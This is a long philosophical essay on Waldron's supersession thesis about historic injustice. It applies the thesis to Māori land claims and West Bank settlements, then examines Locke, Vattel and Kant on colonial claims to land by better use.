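Suppose a family runs a sheep station that brings in NZ$200,000 a year after costs, and that it needs NZ$80,000 to live on. If ownership cannot be divided, the family's need to stay defeats the tribe's whole claim, and the family keeps all NZ$200,000. On Reibold's approach, the family stays but might owe the tribe rent out of the remaining NZ$120,000. If the children later sell up and move to Auckland, the attachment that let the family keep the land is gone, and the tribe recovers the rest of its rights.

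She is persuasive on undeveloped land, where Waldron's reasons for supersession hardly apply. Her treatment of the farm is harder on innocent people. If the family paid the full market price ten years ago, it paid for the income as well as the right to live there, and the rent would make the family bear much of the cost of a nineteenth-century wrong. It seems fairer for the state to pay, because the Crown made the original purchase and has guaranteed the title ever since.

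Reibold also considers a more demanding theory of justice, under which everybody should have roughly equal resources. A small tribe with a claim to half the country would then lose most of it, but so would everyone else with a large estate. She relies on Waldron's 1992 condition that the thesis applies only where people are making an honest attempt to arrange things justly for the future. A government that cites equality against the tribe but lets rich landowners keep their estates fails this condition. This seems to me the most useful restriction on the thesis in practice, because it stops anyone from applying circumstance-sensitivity only to the people they would like to take from.

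In Reibold's argument, the surplus goes to the tribe because the tribe owned the land before the Crown took it. So even if need protects only an honest holder's right to live on the land and use it, splitting up ownership does not open the surplus to everyone. A newcomer with no earlier title could not claim the NZ$120,000 on the same basis, and would need some other reason why the family should not keep it.

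### Whether the injustice has stopped

So far the argument has treated the wrong as something that happened in the nineteenth century. Sanderson thinks this is Waldron's basic mistake, because people are still committing these injustices against Indigenous people alive today. Murdock, a philosopher at San Diego State University, argues similarly that settler colonialism is continuous. She adds that Waldron's emphasis on justice in the present depends on European ideas about time, which confine Indigenous nations to a past that nobody can recover. She mainly criticizes his claim that sovereignty can be superseded, but her point about continuity is also relevant to land.

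On one reading, the objection is that the settlers' descendants still have the land. Waldron agrees that they do. The dispute is about whether their possession is still unjust, and the fact that they have the land cannot settle that.

The objection is much stronger if it refers to what governments and other institutions still do, such as running public services in ways that keep failing Māori or overriding their interests in decisions about land. Waldron replied in 2022 that such facts help determine whether supersession has occurred but do not count against the thesis itself. He is right as a matter of logic, but his own definition of supersession requires a later situation in which nobody lacks what they are entitled to. Critics who can show that present institutions treat Māori unjustly have shown that New Zealand is not yet in that situation. Waldron could still say that New Zealanders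 can correct such injustices without mentioning 1840, but this is less plausible where the institutions grew out of the dispossession.

Sanderson also accepts that putting things right will involve difficult choices and probably sacrifice. This is a fair objection to some uses of the thesis. The present holders' innocence is a good reason not to make them homeless or destitute, but it does not follow that they should sacrifice nothing.

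### What the Crown would still owe

In 2004 Waldron wrote that Māori could properly demand apologies and acknowledgement, and that "at least symbolic compensation" might be due to the descendants of those the Crown had treated unjustly. By 2022 he was more definite, holding that changed circumstances cannot defeat a claim to compensation for the wrong itself. He also distinguished four things that victims of a taking might claim.

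Suppose the Crown wrongfully takes a valley in 1860, and circumstances change so much by 1950 that keeping it is no longer unjust. The claim to restitution lapses in 1950, but the claim to compensation for the 1860 taking survives, like a claim to damages in court. If the Crown fails to pay, it also owes something like interest for the delay. Until 1950, the Crown repeats the injustice each time it withholds the valley when it ought to return it, and it owes compensation for each repetition. The repetitions stop in 1950, but the Crown still owes the compensation that had accumulated by then.

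If the original damages were £100,000, the debt would grow to about £2.4 million after 160 years at 2 per cent compound interest, and to about £53 million at 4 per cent. No theory of justice obviously determines which rate to use, and neither figure includes the compensation for withholding the valley.

Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore argue that Waldron's model would produce many more compensation claims than he realises. They also find it hard to reconcile with his view that justice should look mainly to the present and to the burden remedies would place on people now. For example, a government that owed Ngāi Tahu the full value of the South Island, with interest, could probably pay only by handing over land or by taxing people until they had to sell it. The present holders would then lose through compensation what supersession was supposed to let them keep. If their needs are a reason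 not to take their land, they must also be a reason to limit or postpone compensation. Meyer and Waligore think their own idea of partial supersession makes better sense of the model.

It is also hard to show that anyone alive today has a claim. Besides the non-identity problem, Lambrecht raises a problem of causation. So much else has happened since the 1840s that a given person might have been poor even without the land purchases. If compensation depends on tracing a present injury back to the original wrong, the Crown can always argue that some later policy or economic slump would have had the same effect. Lambrecht avoids this problem by basing the claim on the wrong itself, but then has to explain how a purchase in the 1840s could wrong someone born in 1990. One explanation he discusses is Sanderson's argument that colonial governments violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their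 own institutions, and that this violation continues. A government could restore that right even where it could not return the land.

The answer may be simpler for Ngāi Tahu because the claimant is a tribe. A tribe can outlive its members, so it does not owe its existence to the purchases as a person born in 1990 might. Waldron has doubts about this too, noting that Māori tribes have changed greatly in character since the 1860s and that many descendants of their members now live largely outside them. Sanderson replies that a group keeps its identity as individuals come and go, and that Indigenous land was usually communal property. I find Sanderson more convincing on whether the tribe can make a claim, but Waldron's doubts are a good reason to ask whether the money will reach descendants who have lost touch with the tribe.

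Harrison suggests some remedies that would leave people where they are. The government could reserve positions for Māori, or pay for assistance programmes through taxes on people without Māori ancestry. It could apologise and reform its institutions at once, and transfer resources later if it cannot afford to now. It could also help Māori groups buy property within their original territory when it comes up for sale. New Zealand's 1998 settlement with Ngāi Tahu had some of these features, including an apology, redress worth NZ$170 million and a right of first refusal over certain Crown land. Buying land as it comes onto the market is slow, and the tribe has to wait for others to sell land it says was its own. But this approach returns some of the land without taking anything from holders who want to stay.

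## West Bank settlements and taking in the hope of later legitimacy

The West Bank settlements are the one case in which Waldron applies the thesis to a taking that is still under way. The taking he discusses in New Zealand ended long before he was born. Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan in 1967, Israelis began to settle there soon afterwards, and they were still building settlements when Waldron presented his 2004 article as a paper in Tel Aviv in June 2003.

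In his earlier work, Waldron considers injustice ex post, when only the remedy is left to decide. The settlements require him to consider it ex ante, near the beginning, when the takers can still stop and a government can still remove them. He thinks settlers and their opponents already have something like supersession in mind. Many settlers expect that the world will eventually have to accept their towns, and their opponents want to stop the building for that reason. Both sides mostly use "legitimacy" to mean acceptance by other people, which is not the same as justice. But people decide what to accept partly on moral grounds, so a theory about when to accept the results of an old wrong might affect what settlers do today.

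### The assumption of injustice

Waldron assumes for the sake of argument that founding the settlements was unjust and still is, though he adds that he thinks this undeniable. He has several injustices in mind. Settlers seized land under cover of a military occupation, in breach of the Fourth Geneva Convention. The Israeli authorities made Palestinians meet arbitrary formal tests to prove title, or requisitioned land for security and then passed it to settlers. Settlements also receive an unfair share of water, roads and policing, and the measures that protect them severely restrict their Arab neighbours' movement.

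Supporters of the settlements deny that any of this is unjust. A common legal defence is that no state had legitimate sovereignty over the West Bank in 1967, so Israel took it from nobody. Jewish Philosophy Place's *Israeli Settlements & International Law (Nathaniel Berman)* (2017) summarises an article in which Berman, a professor of international affairs and law at Brown University, criticises this defence. He rejects the idea of terra nullius, or land that belongs to no one, and argues that peoples without a state also have political rights. An occupier holds the territory in something like a trust for their benefit.

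Supersession is no use to a settler who makes the legal defence, because someone who has done nothing wrong has no injustice for circumstances to supersede. Waldron says the thesis is for people who admit the injustice and wonder whether it will last. He expects it to frighten the victims and to give some hope of redemption to settlers who know they are doing wrong. He also refuses to consider any use of the thesis that quietly drops the assumption that the settlements are unjust. This precaution is sensible because people will much more easily accept that a settlement will become just in time if they half believe it was never very unjust.

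### What the thesis recommends beforehand

Suppose a group is planning an unjust seizure of a valley. Under the thesis, the only recommendation at this point is that the group not do it, and Waldron's demand that others stop a present injustice, or reverse it at once, applies in full. The possibility that the situation might become just if everybody left it alone is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone.

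On the day of the seizure, the settlers have homes elsewhere and the owners need their fields. Expecting this to change does not entitle the settlers to the land now, just as turning eighteen next year does not entitle a seventeen-year-old to vote today.

Waldron thinks the prospect of supersession may even strengthen the case for stopping the seizure. Victims who can foresee that their claim will lapse may suffer and despair more, which makes the injustice worse now. A more practical reason, which he does not give here, is that the owners' claim to the valley may expire. They could lose the valley itself with any year of delay, so a government that intends to act has to act early.

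Waldron's argument rules out only one excuse for taking land, the hope that the taking will later become legitimate. It does not address the claim that the taking is just when it happens because the takers need the land or would use it better.

Israel's Supreme Court has ordered at least one early reversal of a taking. As *Settlements in the Supreme Court of Israel* explains, the court would let the army requisition land for a settlement that met a particular security need. But in the Elon Moreh case it found the main motive was political or ideological, so it ordered the settlers out and the land returned. The ruling fits Waldron's demand for immediate reversal, although the court's test would have allowed many of the requisitions he considers unjust.

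Stilz (2017), in *Settlement, expulsion, and return*, gives a rough idea of how long the duty to reverse settlement lasts. She holds that settlement is wrong if the settlers intend to colonise the inhabitants against their will, or if they have adequate territory elsewhere, have no urgent need to move, and would severely harm the inhabitants' way of life by coming. In the first generation, there is a presumption that the settlers should go home and the people they displaced should return. She extends this presumption to later generations in only some cases, which allows for something like supersession but gives the original settlers no hope of benefiting from it.

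### If nobody stops it

Waldron also holds that if the settlements remain and circumstances change in the right way, justice may eventually require people to maintain and support them. He says this later demand would be just as serious as the present demand to dismantle them, and that nobody should deny the settlements the benefit of justice because of how they began.

So a taker has no permission to take land but may not have to give it back later. Waldron argues that it can be true both that founding the settlements was unjust and that their existence is not unjust in later circumstances. The injustice of founding them gave people a reason not to do it and to stop it. He holds that the two judgments are compatible because they concern different situations within one historical process, and he thinks it is a mistake to suppose that every stage of a process must receive the same moral verdict.

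The logic seems right. Nobody should drive drunk, and paramedics should treat a drunk driver who crashes. Few people find these beliefs inconsistent or think that the certainty of treatment makes drunk driving permissible. However, supersession may give settlers the land they did wrong to get, whereas drunk drivers do not set out to get medical treatment.

Under the two judgments, a government could also escape a duty by delaying. Suppose it ought to evacuate a settlement this year but does nothing, and the same happens each year for fifty years. By then it may no longer have the duty, partly because of its own delay. Waldron can correctly say that the government acted wrongly in each of those years and owes compensation for them, but the duty he calls primary will have disappeared without the government ever carrying it out.

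Opinio Juris' *Remedies for Settlements* (2009), a blog post arguing against full reversal, points out that the UN declared Turkey's settlement of northern Cyprus illegal and then drew up a peace plan that would have let the Turkish settlers stay. This compromise shows that negotiators may give up a remedy to get peace, but it does not show supersession, which would require the settlers' presence to have become just. The Greek Cypriots rejected the plan in a 2004 vote.

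According to the same post, a reversal raises the question of which earlier situation to restore, because going back to 1967 would bring back another illegality. Jordan's rule over the West Bank was also unlawful, on this argument, and Jews whom the 1948 war drove from their homes there could not return. Waldron mentions a settler whose outpost stood on the site of a kibbutz that Arab troops overran in that war. That history may give the families from the kibbutz a claim to the site, but it gives none to a settler from Tel Aviv who has no connection with them, and it does not justify seizing the next village.

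### Moral hazard

Many people's first objection is that the thesis creates a moral hazard. The hazard can seem academic when the injustice is 150 years old, but it is more worrying when people are building houses now in the hope that the world will come to accept them.

A made-up example shows how the incentive might work. Suppose a movement would value secure possession of a hilltop at 100, but only at 60 if everyone kept calling it theft. The attempt would use resources it values at 30, and there is a 40 per cent chance that nobody removes the settlers.

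| What the movement expects | Chance of keeping the hilltop | Value if it does | Average result after the cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world never accepts the settlement | 40% | 60 | –6 |
| The world accepts it once circumstances change | 40% | 100 | +10 |
| The same, but the government removes more settlements early | 20% | 100 | –10 |
| The same, but the settlers owe compensation of 50 | 40% | 50 | –10 |

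With these numbers, the expectation of eventual acceptance makes settling worth the risk when it otherwise would not be. Early removal or compensation would take away that incentive. Waldron demands early removal, and supersession does not cancel compensation. The example is weak because it assumes that settlers calculate their expected gains, which a settler who believes God promised him the hilltop will not do. A government that wants to keep the hilltop may also choose neither to remove the settlers nor to make them pay.

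Waldron takes seriously the objection that people should do everything possible to prevent injustice, and so should reject the thesis, or pretend it is false, if doing so would make new takings even slightly less likely. He denies that people should do everything possible to prevent injustice, since they should not hang an innocent man to deter worse crimes. If justice at the later time requires the settlers' descendants to stay, expelling them to deter someone else would likewise use one injustice to prevent another. He says justice requires us to accept whatever moral hazard is left.

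Meyer and Waligore reply that one can also treat the thesis as part of a public conception of justice, a set of principles that people know and act on. Any plausible conception will probably create some moral hazard, but its incentives can still be a reason to prefer it to another. Property law already takes incentives into account. In French law, someone who buys land in good faith from a person who did not own it can become the owner after ten years, while a possessor who knew the land belonged to someone else must wait thirty. The longer period presumably discourages some deliberate squatters, and it hardly seems comparable to hanging an innocent man.

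The disagreement depends on what justice is. Waldron concedes in a footnote that his argument assumes we discover what justice demands and cannot adjust it to get better results overall. On the opposing view, often called constructivism, principles of justice are rules people work out for living together, and a rule's effects are among the reasons for choosing it. For a constructivist, there is no fixed verdict about the descendants' rights that could be withheld, because those rights depend partly on which rule would be best.

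Even so, the reply is not much use against the claims of the people Waldron cares most about. A public rule that left the raiders' infants to die of thirst would be a bad rule, however many raids it prevented. The reply is more convincing on questions beyond basic need, such as who has title to the land, who governs it and how much of it the newcomers may keep. A rule could guarantee children a home and still refuse to give the territory to the movement that brought them there.

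### Why the settlements fit the thesis badly

The waterhole and New Zealand arguments both depend on people having nowhere else to go. Waldron thinks nothing like this is true of the settlers, or likely to become true. Every settlement is within a day's walk of Israel, where the settlers have a right to live. He finds it inconceivable that Israel would shut them out, and expects an Israeli government that judged the settlements illegitimate would probably use force to bring them back.

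Israel removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza in 2005, and soldiers had to carry some of them out. Moving the much larger number in the West Bank would be far harder, but they would still have somewhere to go. Ronen (2020), in *International Human Rights Aspects of Repatriating Israeli Settlers from the West Bank*, considers a withdrawal under an agreement with the Palestinians and concludes that repatriation might encroach on several of the settlers' human rights but would not generally violate them. In 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel is obliged to evacuate all the settlers.

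Waldron also thinks the settlers have the wrong attitude. The thesis suits stranded colonists who have lost their other options and want to make the best of a bad situation by sharing fairly with the people they find there. Many settlers see themselves as the pioneers of a conquest or reconquest. They want more options, and hope to extend Israel's borders so that they can choose between the Jordan Valley and Tel Aviv as other Israelis now choose between Tel Aviv and Haifa. This is a good reason not to compare them to the thirsty Fs, though it would count for less against their grandchildren if Israel ever became closed to them.

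Waldron reaches a different conclusion about Israel itself. Some people believe that the founding of the state in 1948 was unjust, perhaps because its settlers could have stayed in Europe or gone elsewhere. Even if they are right, he argues, the present population has nowhere else to go, and driving it out would be catastrophically unjust. He concludes that either the original settlement was not unjust or its injustice has long since lapsed.

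The claims of Palestinians displaced by the 1948 war are a separate matter, since it is not obvious that Jews can stay only if Palestinians are kept out. Waldron sets property aside and concentrates on the right to return as a resident. The main objection is that the return of perhaps a million refugees would make Israel less of a Jewish state. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much weight national self-determination has in general, and most modern societies have to live with large minorities. But Waldron thinks that if any people ever had a right to a secure homeland, it is the Jews, after the Holocaust and a long history of murderous antisemitism. He does not reach a verdict. He also asks whether the refugees' attachment has faded, but notes that Palestinian leaders have worked to preserve it, partly by making it hard for people to build new lives outside the camps.

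Waldron does not think ethnic cleansing automatically rules out supersession. If one group drives another out and the exiles have no realistic prospect of returning, he says, the population really has changed, and what is just depends on that change. The thesis comes closest to rewarding force here, and the point needs more care than he gives it. Exiles may have no prospect of return because they have died, because the land can no longer support everyone, or because the people who expelled them will not let them back in. That last reason is no more a change in circumstances than a thief's refusal to give back a bicycle. If the takers could let the exiles return tomorrow without unbearable hardship, citing the exiles' lack of prospects as a reason to keep the land amounts to citing their own continuing wrong.

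The infants stranded at the waterhole are different, because by then even their repentant parents could not shorten the march west. So circumstances that the taker created can count only to the extent that the taker cannot now undo them. By this test, the settlers' presence in the West Bank counts for little while they can still move to Israel.

Waldron takes from Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, the idea that losing property is a hardship because it disappoints expectations, which come mainly from the law. If a state wrongly protects an unjust holding for long enough, the only right course left may be to keep protecting it. Waldron uses this to show how important it is that governments not support such holdings in the first place. It also suggests that a government that does support them should pay, as with the New Zealand farms. If Israel encouraged a family to buy a house in a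 settlement, it can buy them another in Israel. That would make up for most of their loss without making a Palestinian landowner give up land.

### Hume and the balance of forces

Waldron considers another way the settlements might become just, one that does not rely on need or attachment. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that property begins with people grabbing things, fighting over them and holding on to what they can. Once possession has more or less stabilised, everyone may gain by agreeing to stop fighting and respect what each person has kept. If the agreement lasts, possession becomes property. Before the agreement, no one's possessions are held justly or unjustly.

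This argument falls just outside the supersession thesis, because on Hume's account the original seizure was not unjust. Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, describes it as a supersession-like effect. Waldron brings it closer to the thesis by supposing that a convention about property did exist in the West Bank between 1949 and 1966. Israel's victory in 1967 overturned the balance of forces that had supported this convention, leaving it fragile. Settlers who now seize land act unjustly by the old convention, but their presence affects the balance of forces from which a new convention will eventually emerge, and the new one will probably recognise some of their holdings.

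As Waldron points out, settlers who rely on this argument have no ground for complaint when Palestinian militants attack them, because the militants can contribute to the balance of forces too. One can still condemn the attacks for other reasons. The argument also gives the settlers no right to win, since it only describes how people may come to see matters if they do.

Critics say that the thesis has more to do with power than morality. Waldron answers that it rests on facts that violence has produced, not on the violence itself. In the waterhole example, the relevant fact is that thirsty people are now close to water, and the raid merely explains how they got there. That is a good answer where need or attachment supports the new arrangement. It is less convincing for the Humean version, in which the settlers' ability to hold the land itself gives them a place in the new convention. Waldron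 says he is far from adamant that his analysis is correct.

The Humean argument is also the most dangerous one for present holders. It gives people a share because peace with them is worth something, so people who cannot fight have nothing to offer in return for one. Hume accepted this consequence in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagines rational creatures living among humans but far too weak to resist them. He says we ought to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. On this view, holders who become too weak to fight can lose what they hold even if nobody's needs have changed.

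### Article 62 and the party that caused the change

International law treats the party responsible for a change in circumstances much more strictly. Under the doctrine of rebus sic stantibus ("while things stand thus"), a state may leave a treaty if the conditions behind it have changed fundamentally. The doctrine now appears in Article 62 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. The article excludes treaties that establish a boundary, and a state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation it owed to the other parties.

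The doctrine also binds states as customary law, but they may use it only in exceptional circumstances, as Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* notes. The International Court of Justice refused to apply it in 1973, in a dispute between Britain and Iceland over fishing limits, and in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube.

Suppose a state promises by treaty to leave its neighbour's valley alone, then moves 50,000 of its citizens in. Thirty years later, it claims that the promise is out of date because the valley is full of people. Article 62 would bar this claim for two reasons. The state foresaw the change, because it planned it, and the change resulted from the state's own breach. If the treaty had drawn the border along the valley, Article 62 would not help the state even if it had done nothing wrong.

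Waldron's thesis contains no such bar, and the waterhole story seems to show that it cannot, because, as Truccone-Borgogno argues, the newcomers need the water just as much whether or not their own side helped cause the shortage. But Article 62 only stops the state that broke its word from using the change in circumstances to escape its obligations. It does not deny that the change happened or that it matters. One could accept a similar rule for takings and still protect children born in the valley. They could claim a home and a living, either in the valley under its rightful government or in their parents' country, but the state that sent their parents could not use their needs to claim the valley.

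Waldron (2006), in *The Half-Life of Treaties*, asks whether the doctrine might apply to the Treaty of Waitangi. He calls this a thought experiment and says he is not urging the New Zealand government to repudiate the treaty. He had previously left open whether putting a people's rights into a treaty might protect them from supersession, but he now doubts it. He is most interested in how people's expectations of government have changed. The treaty promised the chiefs they would keep their authority, but the state has since taken charge of welfare, the economy and the environment throughout the country, and many Māori no longer look to their tribes for protection. A reply whose abstract appears in Turtle Talk's *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* (2007) argues that he misreads what international law offers here.

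Waldron sees that the bar on relying on one's own breach is a problem, because the Crown arguably caused the change itself. He therefore reads the bar narrowly and cites two cases in support. East Germany left the Warsaw Pact in 1990, citing a fundamental change that its own new attitude to the Cold War had helped bring about. Turkey renounced the capitulations, the old legal privileges of foreigners on its soil, partly because its own idea of what a state should be had changed, and the Western powers conceded the point in 1923. Waldron thinks it would have been absurd to hold either country to its treaties on the ground that it had contributed to the change.

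But a country that changes its mind about the Cold War or modernises its courts has not yet broken any promise. These examples count against a broader view, which Waldron attributes to the International Law Commission, that a government's change of attitude or policy can never justify leaving a treaty. They do not show that a state may benefit from a change it produced by violating the treaty. If the New Zealand state grew partly by overriding the authority it had promised to leave with the chiefs, the bar covers that part of its growth. Waldron replies that New Zealanders should still be able to take notice of how much has changed. They can, but the Crown cannot fairly use the chiefs' loss of authority as its reason for no longer owing them that authority.

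## Colonial claims to land by better use, and Kant's reply

Waldron assumes that the original colonial takings were wrong. Many Europeans of the time thought they were just, under a theory that allowed settlers to take land as soon as they arrived, without waiting for circumstances to change. The best-known version of this theory is in the *Second Treatise* (1689) by John Locke, an English philosopher who had also served as secretary to the owners of the Carolina colony.

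### Ten acres in Devonshire

Locke believes that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so he has to explain how anyone can own a part of it without asking everyone else. He argues that people own their bodies and their labour. Whoever picks an apple or ploughs a field has mixed their labour with it, so others may not take it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for them. People may keep only what they can use before it spoils. If a man fences a meadow and lets the grass rot, the land still counts as waste, and anyone may have it.

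Locke adds that enclosing land benefits everyone because enclosed land produces more. He estimates that an enclosed and cultivated acre yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying waste, so a man who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred "may truly be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". He then says the true ratio is nearer a hundred to one, and asks whether a thousand acres of American woods provide as much for their inhabitants as ten acres do in Devonshire. Later he values a year's benefit from an English acre of wheat at £5, and from an equally good American acre at perhaps less than a penny. With 240 pence to the pound, that is a ratio of at least 1,200 to one.

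The last figure is the least reliable, because it is based on what an Indian's produce from the acre would have sold for in England. A family that eats the deer it hunts gets much more from the forest than the venison would fetch in London.

Even if the yields are right, it doesn't follow that everyone gains. Suppose a people hunts over 100 acres, and each acre gives them one unit of food a year. (Real hunters need far more land, but only the proportions matter here.) Settlers arrive and start enclosing land, and each acre they enclose yields ten times as much food, as Locke cautiously estimated.

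| Acres the settlers enclose | Food for the settlers | Food for the hunters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| 50 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Locke argues that a settler who encloses ten acres, and grows as much on them as a hundred uncultivated acres would yield, gives ninety acres to mankind. This is true only if the next nine settlers leave those ninety acres alone. If each of them also encloses ten, total output rises tenfold, but the hunters who lived off the land lose all of it and have no claim to the corn, which belongs to the settlers who grew it.

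Locke could reply that enclosure must leave the hunters enough and as good, but this condition does little to protect hunters whose land already counts as spare. He writes that there are still great tracts of land whose inhabitants have more than they "do, or can make use of", and that these therefore still lie in common. He did not expect enclosure to leave anyone short, because he thought the world had enough land for twice its inhabitants.

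Locke's theory does not let a good farmer take a bad farmer's field, because nobody may meddle with what another person's labour has improved. So the yield ratios alone cannot justify colonists taking land. Locke also has to treat hunting grounds as unused, which a low yield does not show. He grants that an Indian who kills a deer owns it, but gives him no right to preserve the forest that feeds the deer.

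Locke is more generous to the English. He says that nobody may enclose an English common without the other commoners' consent, because they share it by agreement and would be worse off with what remained. A tribe that shares a hunting ground by custom could make the same argument. He also thinks that people who use money may own more land than they need, because they can sell the surplus produce for gold, which never spoils. Land can therefore hardly lie waste in his sense among peoples who use money, so the rule about waste applies mainly to those who don't.

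### Vattel and the duty to cultivate

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel applied similar reasoning to whole nations. In *The Law of Nations, or the Principles of the Law of Nature* (1758), he holds that the earth belongs to mankind in general and has to feed everyone. He derives a duty to cultivate from this in section 81. Hunting and herding were acceptable, he argues, when there were few people, but the population has grown too large to survive if every nation lived that way. He concludes that nations that still live by hunting and herding may not keep more land than they need or can settle and cultivate.

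Section 209 applies this to America. Vattel claims that the "unsettled habitation" of wandering tribes over such a huge area is not true and legal possession. He concludes that Europeans, "too closely pent up at home", could lawfully settle land that the tribes did not particularly need and did not constantly use. He calls this confining the Indians within narrower limits. He praises the Puritans of New England and William Penn for their moderation in buying their land, since on his theory they could have taken some of it without paying.

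Vattel does put limits on colonisers. He calls the conquest of Peru and Mexico a usurpation, because those empires were settled and civilised. He also denies that putting up a monument entitles a nation to more empty land than it occupies, and he gives no more weight to the papal decrees that divided the New World between Spain and Portugal. In an article on Vattel's theory of territory, Mueser argues that the theory depends more on a nation's natural liberty than on a duty to cultivate, and places Vattel among the critics of empire. That may be true of the theory as a whole, but it gave little protection to tribes that, in Vattel's view, did not truly possess their land.

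### What the doctrine needs and Waldron's thesis does not

Anyone who wants to take land on these grounds needs three premises:

- People have a duty to use land productively, at least once others could use it.
- A people that fails in this duty loses its title, or never had one, to the land beyond its needs.
- The would-be taker may judge whether it has failed, and act on that judgment.

Waldron does not rely on any of these claims. In his drought example, the Gs must let the Fs use their waterhole no matter how well the Gs have used the water, and the Gs do not forfeit the waterhole.

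But Vattel shares Waldron's starting point. When he says that a way of life acceptable in an emptier world no longer entitles a people to so much land, he makes the rights of holders who have wronged nobody depend on circumstances. He also appeals to subsistence, as Waldron does, and leaves the tribes some land. The two differ in what newcomers have to show. Vattel's colonists are only crowded at home, and he does not ask whether they could buy land, farm their own more intensively or move elsewhere in Europe. They are closer to the Fs who wanted water for their crops than to the thirsty Fs.

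Vattel's claim that hunting nations could feed only a tenth of the world's people may show that not everyone can live by hunting, but it does not show that a particular tribe must stop hunting or that a particular group of settlers needs that tribe's land.

The premise about judgment is the weakest. Many of the peoples whom English settlers met on the Atlantic coast grew maize, so the description of them as wanderers was often false, and the people who applied it gained by it. Locke warns that without a common judge, people are biased in their own favour and go too far in their own cases, and he treats this as a main reason for having governments. By Locke's own reasoning, a colonist was badly placed to decide whether nearby land lay waste.

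### Kant on contracts and good intentions

Immanuel Kant rejected better-use arguments for colonies in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). In section 15 he denies that people have to build on land or farm it to acquire it. Farming is one sign that someone has taken possession, and other signs take less work. A people may hunt, herd or farm as it likes inside its own boundaries, and its neighbours have no say. If he is right, nobody loses land by failing to use it as productively as possible.

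Kant also asks there whether Europeans may found colonies by force or fraudulent purchase to bring stateless peoples under law and fill land that would otherwise have no civilised inhabitants. He answers that this reasoning is a veil for injustice and would justify any means to a good end.

Kant returns to the subject in section 62, which Lo Re (2020) quotes at length in *Non-State Peoples and Cosmopolitan Exit From the State of Nature*. Kant allows settlers to found a colony if it is far enough from the existing inhabitants not to encroach on anyone's use of land. But where shepherds or hunters depend on great open regions, the settlers need a contract, and it must not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance about giving up land. Kant therefore counts the open country as land in use, whereas Locke and Vattel count much of it as spare.

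Kant's condition about ignorance is hard to meet when, as Sanderson notes, a people's language can barely express the idea of selling land. If one side thinks it is letting guests use a valley and the other thinks it is buying the valley permanently, they have no contract of the kind Kant requires, whatever the price. Kant would presumably have approved of Penn's policy of buying land, but regarded it as something Penn owed the inhabitants.

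Kant considers the usual defence of colonies, that they help the world by civilising their inhabitants and ridding the home country of corrupt men. He replies that such intentions "cannot wash away the stain of injustice in the means". He also considers the objection that without force at the start, the whole earth might still be lawless. He compares this to the excuse of revolutionaries who want to be unjust once so that they can establish justice more securely afterwards. His reply would apply even if the benefits were real and Locke's ratio of a hundred to one were accurate.

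Kant holds that people may turn a stranger away only if doing so would not destroy him, so even a small tribe with a continent to itself may not leave refugees to drown offshore. A shipwrecked sailor can stay until it is safe to leave, but he gets no title to the beach. His position is close to that of the thirsty Fs under a dormant form of supersession.

### Forcing people into a state

Lo Re explains that Kant's theory of property creates a difficulty for his position on colonies. Someone who claims land imposes a duty on everyone else to keep off it, though nobody else has agreed. Kant thinks such a claim can bind others only provisionally until a common authority can enforce everyone's rights equally. People who make claims against each other therefore have a duty to enter a state together, and each may force the others to do so. This seems to permit colonists to land, claim a field,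 and use an army to bring anyone who objects under a common government.

Stilz answers that the settlers chose to come. Someone who can avoid an unwilling neighbour by going home should do so, and may not force that neighbour into a state. Lo Re doubts that this is enough. One of two families in the same valley could also move, so Stilz has to explain why contact between them is any less avoidable. Lo Re thinks that nomads and settlers have a duty to deal with each other peacefully even without a shared culture, but that neither side has a right to impose its culture or to isolate itself for ever. He also thinks that outsiders may not force the nomads to form a state among themselves.

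Lo Re has found a gap in Kant's theory, but Stilz's answer is more useful here because avoidability can change. A settler who landed last month can leave, but his great-grandchildren, who have no other country, probably can't. Avoidability can then explain both why the first settlers were wrong to use force and why their descendants and the original inhabitants need common laws.

### People who live side by side

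Kant gave everyone a right to visit other peoples and propose trade, but no right to settle where others already lived (Waldron 2004). Kant was less clear about what should happen once intruders had settled anyway. Waldron takes Kant's principle that people who live "unavoidably side by side" must enter a common legal order and applies it to the later generations, who did not choose their neighbours.

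Waldron's 2011 paper *The Principle of Proximity* explains why the duty falls mainly on neighbours. People have their most frequent and varied conflicts with those who live nearest, over things like fences, water, debts, noise and marriages. General law can govern a dispute between distant traders, but Waldron thinks that so many kinds of conflict in one place require the dense and complicated law of a state. Members of such a state need not share an ethnicity, and he defends the principle against critics who think people must trust one another before they can form a political community.

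None of this excuses the people who moved close in the first place. In *Kant's critique of slavery and colonialism*, an extract from the 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Kant condemns desert peoples who treat their nearness to nomadic tribes as a right to plunder them. A colonist who moves next door and then cites the duty to share a government relies on nearness in much the same way. He had a duty to stay away or make an honest contract, and a later duty to live under common laws cannot make his arrival lawful.

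The principle also leaves open whose legal order the neighbours should share. New Zealand had Māori law in 1840, and the duty to live under common laws could have required settlers to accept the chiefs' authority. Waldron prefers to give sovereignty to all the residents of a territory rather than to one ethnic group. Meyer and Waligore point out that a Kantian could instead let the terms depend on how people came to be neighbours, which would leave room for treaties and shared sovereignty. That version is more plausible where one side has repeatedly broken its promises, because people who have learned to distrust a state have a reason to withhold some powers from it, even if they agree that they need common laws with their neighbours.

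### The gap between two governments

Waldron's *Supersession and Sovereignty*, a 2006 lecture issued as a paper in 2013, extends the thesis from land to the right to govern. Suppose a colonial power unjustly seized that right from an Indigenous people in the nineteenth century, and the descendants now ask for it back. As in his article on the Treaty of Waitangi, Waldron points out that people now expect much more of a state, and he concludes that sovereignty should not revert to a body that cannot do what a modern state does.

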